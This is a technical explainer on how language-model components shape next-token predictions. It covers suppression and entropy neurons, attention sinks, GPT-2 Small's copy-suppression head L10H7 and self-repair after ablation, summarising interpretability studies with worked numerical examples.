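The weights don't show when a suppression neuron fires, so Gurnee and colleagues also looked at activations. Neurons that suppress years fire far more often when the next token is a year. This can lower the average loss if the model would otherwise overestimate the probability of a year. Suppose a neuron fires in contexts where the model gives years a total probability of 90%, but a year follows only 80% of the time. Lowering the year logits by 0.81 corrects the probability to 80% and reduces the average loss on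 the question "year or not" from 0.54 to 0.50 nats. In every five such contexts, the loss rises on average in the four where a year follows, but it falls by more than the combined increase in the one where a year doesn't.

Several neurons often promote or suppress the same set of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that each neuron separately estimates whether, say, a year comes next, and that the errors partly cancel when the model adds the estimates. Very few universal neurons have nearly the same weights as another, which fits this idea but would also fit neurons that respond similarly to common inputs and have different secondary uses.

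### Four proposed stages

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) place these neurons in a larger account of what happens at each depth in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They studied GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on a million tokens of text. In one test they deleted a single layer, so that the residual stream skipped it. In another they swapped two neighbouring layers.

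The models kept 72 to 95% of their top predictions under these changes. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Deleting or moving the first layer, by contrast, ruined the predictions and left the model very unsure of the next token. From this and other evidence, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | join neighbouring tokens into words and names | first layer is indispensable; early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
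| Feature engineering | build up information about the context | earlier studies' probes improve, but the logit lens makes little progress |
| Prediction ensembling | turn that information into likely next tokens | prediction neurons appear; the logit lens approaches the final output |
| Residual sharpening | remove or correct what would spoil the prediction | suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons; MLP writes are longest |

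The stages overlap, and averages over many tokens can hide what happens to any particular kind of token. Prediction neurons are most common at about 85% of the model's depth, and suppression neurons are most common in the last few layers. Both densities vary a lot between model families. In the Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons per layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, several times the shares in GPT-2 and Pythia.

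Swapping the last two layers ruins Pythia's predictions but leaves most of GPT-2's intact. If late neurons only added fixed amounts to the logits, their order wouldn't matter, so Pythia's last layer must depend heavily on what the layer before it writes. Lad and colleagues think GPT-2 may be more robust because it was trained with dropout, which randomly removes parts of the signal, and has fewer parameters per layer. They also found that attention writes more, relative to the MLP, in GPT-2's last layer than in the layers just before it, and speculate that tied embeddings are the cause. They didn't test these explanations.

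To look for ensembling directly, they trained linear probes to predict whether the next token is "ing", using 32 prediction and suppression neurons. Probes on groups of neurons did better than probes on single neurons, and those on groups of prediction neurons were more accurate than the model itself. This is weak evidence for ensembling, because a probe with more inputs can nearly always do better, and the probe only has to answer yes or no, while the model chooses among some 50,000 tokens. The single-neuron results are more informative. The best of these probes used suppression neurons and came close to the model's accuracy, so a neuron that suppresses "ing" carries good information about when "ing" will come, much like the neurons that suppress years.

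### What the suppression neurons might be for

Lad and colleagues suggest three possible functions for the final stage: deleting features that are no longer needed, making invalid tokens less likely, and calibrating the model's confidence. In the published version, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025) say the model suppresses irrelevant features in this stage, which is closest to the first function.

In the last layer, deleting an old feature is hard to distinguish from changing the logits or the LayerNorm scale, because the feature can harm the prediction there only through one of those two.

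A neuron that deletes a feature has to write against a direction it reads, so deletion should be detectable from the weights. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found 1,729 neurons that strongly promote or suppress a narrow set of tokens. About 16% of them write against one of their input directions, compared with 4% of all neurons in the model. Deletion is more common among these neurons, but most of them do something else. The true share could be higher, because Gerstner and Schütze count a neuron only if the cosine between its output direction and an input direction is below −0.5.

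The idea that suppression neurons mainly rule out invalid tokens is less plausible. Removing a set of impossible tokens with a total probability of 0.001 lowers the loss by only about 0.001 nats, so training creates little pressure for a neuron to do this. A neuron with this role should also fire where its tokens don't fit, but Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire where the tokens they suppress would fit.

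Calibration fits that firing pattern best. It also fits the logit lens results for some Pythia models, where the predictions sometimes become less certain over the last layers. Suppression can lower the model's confidence by acting on the top token, or raise it by acting on that token's rivals. A few neurons in the last layers change confidence without favouring any tokens. But the evidence for calibration is only correlational. Deleting the last layer also removes its attention heads and prediction neurons, so it is weak evidence about what the suppression neurons do. If they calibrate the model, ablating only those that suppress years should make it predict years too confidently.

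### When activations change sign

A suppression neuron lowers its tokens only if its activation is positive, because a negative write multiplied by a negative activation promotes them. In GPT-2 this hardly matters, since the GeLU never goes below about −0.17. Pythia and the Phi models in this study have MLPs of the same kind. But most recent open models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is a product:

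activation = σ(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

The second factor can be strongly negative, so the neuron can either add or subtract w_out. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged but reverses the skew of W_U w_out, so a "prediction neuron" would be reclassified as a "suppression neuron". In a gated model, we therefore can't tell from the sign of the skew alone whether a neuron promotes or suppresses tokens.

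In OLMo-7B, for example, the strongest effect of neuron 30.10972 is to promote "when", even though its output vector points away from that token and its skew therefore suggests suppression. Negative activations reverse the vector's effect, and the neuron's activations ranged from −6.1 to +2.7 in 20 million tokens of text. It promotes "when" where a time expression fits but the model isn't yet predicting "when".

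Gerstner and Schütze therefore multiply the skew by the cosine between w_gate and w_in. If the two vectors point the same way, an input that opens the gate usually makes the second factor positive too. This rule gives them 1,319 prediction and 410 suppression neurons among the model's 352,256, along with 1,000 partition neurons, a number they fixed in advance. They don't trust the rule much. For most neurons, the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine predicts little. Even a strong cosine can give the wrong label. Neuron 31.9634, for example, has a cosine of −0.72 and counts as a prediction neuron for "again", but its strongest activations are positive and suppress "again".

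More recent work suggests that such neurons are common. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a typical gated neuron's activations are mostly near zero, with occasional large positive or negative values. The gate is usually positive in both cases, and w_in determines the activation's sign, so the same neuron can promote a set of tokens in one context and suppress it in another.

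So only part of the depth pattern has been confirmed in gated models. Gerstner and Schütze find that neurons with a strong effect on a narrow set of tokens occur mostly in the final layers of OLMo-7B, as in GPT-2. We can't tell from the weights whether suppression overtakes prediction at the very end. To find out, one would have to classify each activation instead of each neuron, by multiplying the sign of the activation by the sign of the skew.

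Kurtosis doesn't have this problem, because reversing every sign leaves it unchanged. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) tested it on neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that an earlier study had linked to single concepts. The median neuron in this group has higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. In a newer OLMo model, kurtosis rises sharply early in training, so high kurtosis isn't just a by-product of the architecture.

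A low kurtosis, however, doesn't mean that a neuron has no particular tokens. It may affect several unrelated sets at once, which makes the distribution look more normal. Avrahamy and colleagues separate such sets by rotating a weight vector w into a nearby vector v that minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of W_U v) + 1 − cos(w, v)

They then mask the tokens that stand out in v and repeat the search, 50 times for each weight vector. They also mask known undertrained tokens, because the search would otherwise tend toward them. Each v is a candidate for one of the neuron's functions.

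To test these candidates, they removed one v at a time from w_out and used Patchscopes to have the model express the remaining vector in words. The removed v's tokens became 87 to 90% less frequent, while removing a different v from the same neuron made them 14 to 24% more frequent on average. A single output vector can evidently hold several sets of tokens that can be removed separately. Part of this result follows from the test's design, since W_U determines both the direction they remove and the tokens they count. The test also decodes the vector in isolation, so it doesn't measure how removing a set would change the model's predictions on ordinary text.

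## Neurons that change confidence without choosing a token

Some neurons in the last layer have large output weights but barely change any logit relative to the other logits. Gurnee and colleagues found one in GPT-2 Medium, neuron 23.945, while looking at neurons with unusually large weights. Weight decay shrinks every weight at each training step, so large weights normally persist only if they help lower the loss. This neuron had the 15th largest weights in the model, yet its effects on the logits varied less across the vocabulary than any other neuron's. Gurnee and colleagues therefore suspected it works through its only other route to the output, the final LayerNorm's scale.

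When they set its activation to higher values, the scale rose sharply and the entropy of the prediction increased, but the rank of the correct token hardly changed, so they called it an entropy neuron. Entropy is −Σ_i p_i log p_i, which is zero if one token has all the probability and largest if all tokens are equally likely. Katz and Belinkov had noticed such neurons in 2023 and suggested that the neurons add a constant bias to the residual stream.

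### How a longer vector lowers confidence

Stolfo and colleagues explain the effect by the near-null space of W_U. Split the final vector x into two perpendicular parts, b in the near-null space and a in the remaining directions. If x has mean zero and the gains are folded into W_U, then

s(x) = √((|a|² + |b|²) / d)

z_i − z_k ≈ (w_i − w_k) · a / s(x)

A write to b leaves the numerator unchanged but makes s(x) larger, so all differences between logits shrink by the same factor. Suppose a has length 3, b is zero, and a neuron adds a vector of length 4 in the near-null space. The length of x rises from 3 to 5, and three logits of 2, 1 and 0 shrink to 60% of their values:

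| | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 |
| After | 1.2, 0.6, 0 | 0.541, 0.297, 0.163 | 0.99 |

The tokens stay in the same order. The write has the same effect as raising the softmax temperature from 1 to 1.67.

The effect of a write also depends on b, the part of x already in the near-null space. If b is zero, a write of length 0.3 makes x only 0.5% longer. If b has length 4, the same write along b makes x 4.9% longer, and a write in the opposite direction makes it shorter. Gurnee and colleagues found that raising the activation of neuron 22.2882, whose output vector is roughly opposite to that of 23.945 (cosine −0.89), lowers the entropy. In some cases, raising the activation of 23.945 also lowered the entropy. This would happen if b pointed against 23.945's output vector at those positions, but they didn't test this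 explanation.

In GPT-2, the final LayerNorm has a bias β, which adds a fixed offset W_U β to the logits after the division. As x gets longer, the prediction therefore approaches the softmax of these offsets. If the offsets encode token frequencies, an entropy neuron also moves the prediction towards those frequencies. RMSNorm models such as LLaMA2 have no such bias, so their predictions move towards a uniform distribution instead.

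### Holding the scale fixed

In GPT-2 Small, the singular values of W_U drop to nearly zero around index 755 of 768, leaving a near-null space of about 12 dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues selected six last-layer neurons whose output weights are large and whose cosines with the unembedding vectors vary little. All six write almost exclusively into the near-null space.

To measure how much of a neuron's effect goes through the scale, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated it, using 25,600 tokens of web text, and recorded the average absolute change in loss. This is the total effect. They then repeated the ablation with the LayerNorm scale held at its original value, which gives the direct effect. The share that goes through LayerNorm is

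1 − direct effect / total effect

For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the direct and total effects were about the same. For the six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect. Stolfo and colleagues had selected these neurons for their weak direct effect, so the substantial total effect is the more informative result. Because the effects are given as absolute values, they don't show whether a neuron makes predictions better or worse.

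Neurons with the same pattern also appear in other GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and LLaMA2 models, up to 7 billion parameters. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating these neurons changes the entropy but rarely the top token. The share of their effect that goes through LayerNorm varies by model. It is about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, where most of the effect is direct.

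In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing the division by s(x) with division by a constant, one LayerNorm at a time. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating any of three entropy neurons raised the loss. The effect was weaker in a control model fine-tuned with its LayerNorms in place, and it disappeared in the model without them. This is expected from the mechanism, because only the direct effect remains when the scale is constant. The disappearance also shows that fine-tuning didn't give these neurons a new role.

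The model without LayerNorm is more confident than the original, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rises from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing the entropy neurons is only one cause. On OpenWebText, the model's loss is just 0.025 nats higher than the control's, so whatever LayerNorm contributes to calibration seems to have little effect on average loss.

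The scale also matters for components other than entropy neurons. In the original GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues estimated the direct effect of every attention head on the correct token's logit while treating the scale as constant. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect.

### Hedging on repeated text

Neuron 11.2378 has one of the strongest effects on entropy in GPT-2 Small. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at the average and compared the loss on each token with and without the cap. The neuron slightly raises the loss where the model is right and lowers it where the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model confidently but wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduces the resulting loss.

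Repeated text is a good test because models become very confident when they recognise a repetition. Attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages once each. Four of the six entropy neurons had clearly different activations in the second half. When the researchers capped neuron 11.2378's activation in the second half at its first-half average, the entropy fell by up to 70%. Capping some of the others raised it slightly, so not every entropy neuron lowers confidence.

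In these artificial sequences the repetition always continues, so lowering the model's confidence only raises the loss. In ordinary text, lower confidence can reduce the loss, because a second "Mr." may introduce a different person. Capping the neuron's activation lowered the entropy by up to 20% in 1,000 natural texts that repeat a run of six tokens. Another neuron, 11.2870, is active mainly on the first few tokens of a repetition, when it is least clear that the repetition will continue.

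The neurons depend on the induction heads. On repeated text, neuron 11.2378 has an average activation of about 9. This falls to about 4 when the strongest induction head, head 1 in layer 5, attends only to the start of the text. When Stolfo and colleagues instead replace that head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation stays near 8. The neuron evidently responds mostly to a general signal that text is repeating, not to the particular token the head copies. Later MLPs and a last-layer head seem to pass this signal to five of the six neurons, which don't receive it directly from the induction heads.

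If entropy neurons make a model less confident about repetition, they might also hold back copying. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy", give the answer it learned in training, or say something else. Mean-ablating the entropy neurons changed the type of answer for at most 1% of prompts in each of five models.

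When Tighidet and colleagues ablated entropy neurons, 2 to 6% of the answers in the "something else" category became copies in four of the models, compared with less than 1% when they ablated random neurons. But at most 0.5% of the learned answers became copies in those models, so there is little evidence that entropy neurons promote learned facts over the context. The test records only the top token, so it can't detect a neuron that changes confidence without reordering the tokens. The results also depend heavily on the replacement value. In Llama-3-8B, 0.1% of answers changed with the median activation and 99.5% with a value three standard deviations above the mean.

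### Token frequency neurons

A model can also hedge by predicting something closer to the overall token frequencies, which are the best guess if one knows nothing about the context. In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found that the more uncertain a prediction is, the closer it tends to be to these frequencies. They computed the frequencies P(i) from the model's training text and defined a direction in the space of logits:

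v_i = log P(i) − (average of log P(k) over the vocabulary)

Adding c × v to the logits multiplies each token's probability by P(i)^c, and the softmax then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This shifts probability toward common tokens when c is positive and toward rare ones when c is negative.

To find neurons that work through this direction, they ablated each last-layer neuron and then restored the logits along v. If z are the original logits and z′ the logits after ablation, the restored logits are

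z′ + ((z − z′) · v / |v|²) v

For example, let v = (2, 0, −2) for three tokens, and suppose an ablation changes the logits by (3, −1, −1). The part of this change along v is (2, 0, −2). Undoing this part leaves a change of (1, −1, 1), which is the neuron's effect apart from token frequency. Stolfo and colleagues use the name "token frequency neurons" for those whose change in loss becomes much smaller after this step. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, about 60% of these neurons' effect on the loss goes through v.

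One of them, neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M, brings predictions closer to the token frequencies when it is active, even though it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model, on average, predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. The derivative of the KL divergence suggests a different explanation. If q is the model's prediction, then

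rate of change of KL(P ‖ q) with c, at c = 0: Σ_i (q_i − P(i)) v_i

This is positive when the prediction gives common tokens more probability than their frequency in the training text, and suppressing common tokens then brings q closer to P. But training pushes the average prediction to match the frequencies, so this bias shouldn't be large over all text. The published example covers only positions where the model's top prediction was right, and those predictions probably favour common tokens, so the selection of positions could explain the result.

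Token frequency neurons don't always lower confidence. On repeated text, ablating three of them in Pythia 410M raises the entropy, while ablating neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small lowers it. Ablating entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small changes the output distribution's distance from the token frequencies more than ablating token frequency neurons does. This would make sense if the offset W_U β encodes those frequencies.

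### Attention sinks in the lowest singular directions

In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) reports that the direction with by far the largest singular value of W_U in LLaMA2 closely tracks token frequency. The paper is mainly about the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, which Cancedda calls "dark". In LLaMA2 13B, these are 256 of 5,120 directions.

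Attention weights sum to one, so heads with nothing useful to read tend to attend to the marker at the start of the text, which is called an attention sink. In LLaMA2 13B, the MLP in layer 3 adds a very long vector at the marker's position, almost entirely in the dark directions. This vector stays in the residual stream until the last few layers remove it.

Cancedda removed directions from the residual stream, starting with the smallest singular values, and measured the loss on 405 prompts. For the early layers, even removing only the dark directions raised the loss considerably. To find out why, Cancedda exchanged the filtered parts between different texts instead of deleting them. This changes every position except the start marker, which has the same vector in every text. The sudden rise in loss disappeared, but filtering only the marker's vector brought it back. The rise therefore comes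 mainly from losing the sink rather than information about the text.

Removing many other directions does little harm if the filter keeps the dark ones. Removing the quarter of directions just above the dark ones after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74 nats. But removing directions that are dark for both W_E and W_U after layer 3 made the model repeat "1969" over and over. Cancedda suggests that this happens because heads without a sink copy too much from earlier tokens.

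Attention sinks and entropy neurons can use the same directions without interfering much, because the sink vector appears at one position in the middle layers, while the neurons act at every position in the last layer. In other models, sinks may depend less on a long vector. In GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm, the first token's vector grows to a length of about 300 to 500, compared with about 3,600 in the original. Yet Baroni and colleagues report that the share of heads using the first token as a sink fell only from 55% to 45%.

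### Whether every model has a near-null space

A random matrix of the same shape as GPT-2 Small's W_U has no near-null space. Its smallest singular value is about

(√V − √d) / (√V + √d) = 0.78

times its largest. Centring can't explain the drop in GPT-2 Small either. Subtracting the mean unembedding vector changes W_U by a matrix of rank one, which can add at most one near-null direction. LayerNorm's own subtraction of the mean accounts for one more. Folding could have a larger effect, since each gain close to zero makes one coordinate of the residual stream nearly invisible to W_U. Such a direction would still be near-null for the model as a whole, but the cause would be LayerNorm's gains, not the unembedding matrix.

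Tying and vocabulary size don't explain the differences between models by themselves:

| Model | Tied | Vocabulary | Share of effect through LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | yes | 50,257 | about 80% |
| LLaMA2 7B | no | 32,000 | about 80% |
| Pythia | no | about 50,300 | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2B | yes | 256,000 | 30–40% |

Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout plays a part. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The version trained with dropout has smaller singular values, especially among the last ten or so. The comparison covers only one pair of models and only their singular values, not their entropy neurons.

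The size of the near-null space also depends on the cutoff. Tighidet and colleagues say they start it at a sharp drop in the singular values. They count 40 dimensions in GPT-2, while Stolfo and colleagues count about 12. In the other four models Tighidet and colleagues study, from Pythia-1.4B to Llama-3-8B, the space is exactly 2.34% of the width, which looks more like a fixed cutoff than a natural boundary. Cancedda finds that the singular values in LLaMA2 13B decline only at the very end of the spectrum, so most of the dark directions are probably weak rather than null.

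The mechanism has some support in a newer model, Gemma 2 2B. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each residual stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Near the end of the model, 0.4% of these directions were strongly aligned with the ten lowest singular directions of W_U. Removing one of these aligned directions from the stream changed the entropy far more than removing random ones, and the change was much smaller when Sun and colleagues froze the RMSNorm scale. Other aligned directions hardly affected the entropy, so a component can write into the lowest directions without regulating confidence.

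Large weights aren't a reliable sign of an entropy neuron either. In Llama-3-8B, Tighidet and colleagues found smaller output weights than most in neurons with the other two properties, which are little variation in their logit effects and a large share of their output in the directions that affect the logits least. The weights of entropy neurons seem to change little after pretraining. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds largely the same entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions, with nearly the same relation between weight norm and logit variance. So if post-training changes a model's confidence, the cause is more likely a change in when these neurons activate or in other parts of the model.

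## Attention heads that suppress copying

Entropy neurons make a model less confident without targeting a particular token. An attention head can lower the prediction for a specific token because it can attend to earlier tokens in the text. The best-studied example is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (L10H7), which is the subject of *Copy Suppression*.

In the prompt "All's fair in love and", the next word should be "war". With L10H7 ablated, GPT-2 Small predicts "love" instead. The head normally prevents this mistake in three steps:

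1. Components in earlier layers raise the logit of "love", which is already in the context.
2. At the position of "and", L10H7 detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. They use the term "negative heads" for all heads that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens. Another negative head in GPT-2 Small, L11H10 in the last layer, also suppresses copying, though less strongly.

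To see how typical the example is, they looked at the 5% of predictions in OpenWebText where L10H7 helps most, which account for half of the head's total reduction in loss. They counted a prediction as copy suppression if the same token was among the ten most likely next tokens just before the head (by the logit lens), the two tokens the head attended to most, and the ten tokens whose logits it lowered most. 80% of the sampled predictions met all three conditions. In one of them, the text reads "easy-to-guess Adobe", and the head lowers the logit of a second "Adobe" in favour of "passwords".

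### What the head writes

Most of L10H7's effect on the loss comes directly from its write to the logits and not through later layers. The relevant table is therefore

W_U W_OV MLP0(W_E)

where MLP0(W_E) holds the effective embeddings. Column t lists what the head adds to every logit when it attends only to token t, apart from LayerNorm's scale. If the head suppresses what it attends to, the entry for t in column t should be strongly negative. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, this diagonal entry is among the ten lowest of the 50,257 in its column, which would happen by chance for only 0.02%. For 98.86%, it is in the lowest 5%.

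The table is based on the assumption that a position contains information about only one token, which isn't true in running text. McDougall and colleagues therefore also collected cases from OpenWebText in which the head gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention. In 78.24% of these cases, that token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

In many of these cases, the head lowers another token's logit even more than the attended token's. The other token is usually a variant of the attended token, such as " prison" when the head attends to " prisons". When "Berkeley" has no space before it, the tokenizer splits it into "Ber" and "keley", and attending to "keley" lowers the logit of " Berkeley", which is a single token. Similar unembedding vectors only partly explain this. The average cosine similarity between the unembedding vectors of the attended token and the more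 strongly suppressed variant is 0.52. If the head wrote exactly opposite to the attended token's vector, the variant's logit could fall further only if the variant's vector were almost twice as long as the attended token's. The head must therefore also write in other directions that lower the variants' logits.

The tokens that the head suppresses least are mostly function words, such as "of", "that", "their" and "the". This makes sense, because seeing "of" once in a text hardly changes how likely it is to appear again.

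### Where the head attends

The second table shows which tokens the head attends to if its query contains nothing but a prediction:

W_U W_QK MLP0(W_E)

Each row of the matrix corresponds to a predicted token t, represented by its unembedding vector w_t, and each column to a context token u, represented by the vector m_u. The entry for t and u is w_tᵀ W_QK m_u. The diagonal entry is the largest in its row for 95.72% of tokens. For example, if "love" is predicted, the head would attend more to "love" than to any other token in the vocabulary.

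GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the unembedding vector of "love" is also its embedding, apart from processing. A head that looked for copies of the current token might therefore produce the same strong diagonal. To test this, McDougall and colleagues replaced the unembedding vectors in the queries with effective embeddings, so that the queries and keys both represented tokens the model had read. If L10H7 only matched similar vectors, its diagonal should have been at least as strong after this change. Instead, the diagonal entries ranked much lower in their rows, while duplicate token heads showed the opposite pattern. L10H7 evidently responds to the token the model is predicting rather than the one it has just read.

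### An ablation that keeps only this mechanism

To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, which neither table does, McDougall and colleagues remove everything else the head does and check how much the model's predictions change. This method, called copy suppression-preserving ablation, has two parts.

The first part restricts what the head writes. The head's output is a sum of contributions from the tokens it attends to. This part projects each contribution onto the unembedding vector of the token it came from, and keeps the result only if it is negative. When the head attends to "love", it can then write only along the unembedding vector of "love", and only to lower that token's logit.

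The second part restricts which tokens contribute. At each position, the logit lens ranks the tokens in the context by how strongly the model predicts them just before the head. The top 5% keep their contributions, and the average contribution replaces each of the other contributions. After "All's fair in love and", "love" passes this filter because the model is about to predict it.

If p is the model's normal distribution, the score compares the restricted head with a mean-ablated one:

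share explained = 1 − average KL(p ‖ p with restricted head) / average KL(p ‖ p with mean-ablated head)

On OpenWebText, the share is 76.9%. It rises to 88.1% among the 1% of predictions where mean ablation changes the output most. The restriction on writing causes most of the loss of accuracy. It gives 81.1% by itself, while the restriction on tokens gives 95.2%.

These percentages need to be compared with those of other heads, because the same restrictions also preserve more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. L10H7 scores higher than any of them, but a score of 50% would not be evidence of copy suppression. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses this ablation to score heads throughout training, and the same caution applies to those scores.

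The result also depends on the measure:

| Test | Measure | Share of L10H7's effect explained |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrictions | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both restrictions | average change in loss | 82% |
| Both restrictions | average absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Attention recomputed from unembedding directions | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted adjustments | KL divergence | 61% |

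The 82% and 45% figures differ because errors in opposite directions cancel in the first. Suppose mean ablation raises the loss by 0.3 at one position and lowers it by 0.1 at another, while the restricted head leaves errors of +0.1 and −0.1. The restricted head then explains all of the average change in loss but only half of the average absolute change. Such cases are common because L10H7 worsens the prediction at almost as many positions as it improves it. McDougall and colleagues find the same for nearly all heads in the last three layers.

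KL divergence also gives little weight to unlikely tokens. If the head lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.0001 to 0.00005, the loss rises by 0.69 nats, but that token adds only 0.00007 nats to the KL divergence. The restricted head acts only on tokens the model already predicts as likely, so it loses many effects of this kind. The 76.9% is therefore a good estimate of the share of L10H7's influence on likely tokens that copy suppression explains, but not of the share of its total effect on the loss.

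### What else the query contains

The ablation shows that the head mostly acts on tokens the model is predicting. It leaves the attention weights unchanged, so it doesn't show how the head finds those tokens. The simplest explanation would be that L10H7 reads the size of the residual stream's component along each token's unembedding vector.

To test this, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the head's attention to each token from that component alone and left its output unrestricted. Only 25% of the effect remained. The share rose to 61% when they also included the unembedding vectors of related words and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. The second version is a less convincing explanation because the fitted numbers can absorb differences between tokens that are unrelated to the current prediction. In most of the worst remaining failures, the head had attended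 most strongly to a capitalised word.

The missing information is perpendicular to the predicted token's unembedding vector. In the indirect-object task, the output of the heads that copy the right name has a part along that name's unembedding vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part contributes slightly more than the parallel part to L10H7's stronger attention to that name. McDougall and colleagues don't know what the perpendicular part represents, but they find that the two parts tend to matter at the same positions, so it probably doesn't serve an unrelated function. It could, for example, indicate that the model is copying a word without specifying which one, much as one of GPT-2 Small's entropy neurons responds to a general signal of repetition.

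*All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, says the team long believed that the unembedding vector was the main input to the query. All their early experiments supported this, including the table that gave the 95.72% figure. But the table only shows how the head would respond to a query built from that vector. Changing the query in real text revealed that it also contains other information.

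### Why the head looks harmful in some tasks

Researchers first found negative heads in narrow tasks, where the heads seemed to make the model's predictions worse. In the indirect-object task, L10H7 and L11H10 lower the logit of the correct name after the name mover heads have copied it. The model still predicts the correct name, but by a smaller margin.

Olsson and colleagues (2022) found heads in large models that do the opposite of induction heads. After "Barack Obama … Barack", such an anti-induction head attends to "Obama" and lowers its logit. McDougall and colleagues compared this behaviour with suppression of the correct name across GPT-2 and Pythia models. Among heads that showed both, those that suppressed repeated random tokens most also tended to suppress the correct name most. In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 ranked first on both measures. One general mechanism can therefore look like two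 task-specific ones, and in both tasks it lowers the correct answer's logit only because that answer repeats an earlier token.

In ordinary text, L10H7 seems to make the model better calibrated. McDougall and colleagues removed each head's direct contribution from the final logits and measured the entropy and an overconfidence score, which is 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for a model that is always certain. L10H7 raises the entropy and lowers overconfidence, while most heads do the reverse. They also report that removing L10H7's direct effect makes an overconfident model underconfident. But removing a head that lowers overconfidence should make the model more overconfident, so one of the two statements probably has the wrong sign.

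### How suppression hides the effect of an ablation

When researchers ablate an important component, later components often make up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair. Copy suppression causes self-repair without any mechanism for detecting damage. If the head that predicted "love" is ablated, L10H7 has nothing to suppress, so its negative contribution disappears too.

The following invented numbers for the indirect-object task show the effect on the logit difference between the right and the wrong name:

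| Component | Before ablation | After ablating the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Negative heads | −1.0 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Backup heads | +0.2 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| Total | +2.2 | +1.2 | −1.0 |

The name movers contributed 3 to the total, but ablating them lowers it by only 1 because later components make up for the other 2. The negative heads account for 0.8 of that 2, or 40%. Measured this way in GPT-2 Small, the negative heads L10H7 and L11H10 account for 39% of the self-repair. Their response depends on the name movers. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to these two heads with activations from sentences with other names, both heads attended about equally to the right and the wrong name.

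Unlike heads that suppress copying, backup heads copy names, but they attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied. When the name movers are ablated, backup heads attend to that name more and so raise its logit. Removing the right name's unembedding direction from the signal they receive barely changes most backup heads, so those heads must detect the earlier copying in some other way.

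L11H10 also compensates for the loss of L10H7. If L10H7 doesn't suppress "love", the prediction is still strong when it reaches the last layer, so L11H10 suppresses it more. Measuring a negative head's effect by ablating it alone therefore underestimates what the head normally does.

Self-repair also occurs beyond GPT-2 and this task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in language models and found that another layer often compensated, even in models trained without dropout. They also found that late MLPs tend to lower the logit of the most likely token.

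Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, examined single heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined self-repair as

self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect on that logit)

Many late heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair on average, but the repair was rarely complete. Its size varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original effect.

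Part of it comes from the final LayerNorm. Heads that strongly promote the right token often write in much the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing one makes the vector shorter and enlarges everything that is left. If S is the normal scale and S′ the scale after ablation, and no other component changes,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

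Suppose the correct token has a centred logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most. Their summary describes this figure as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

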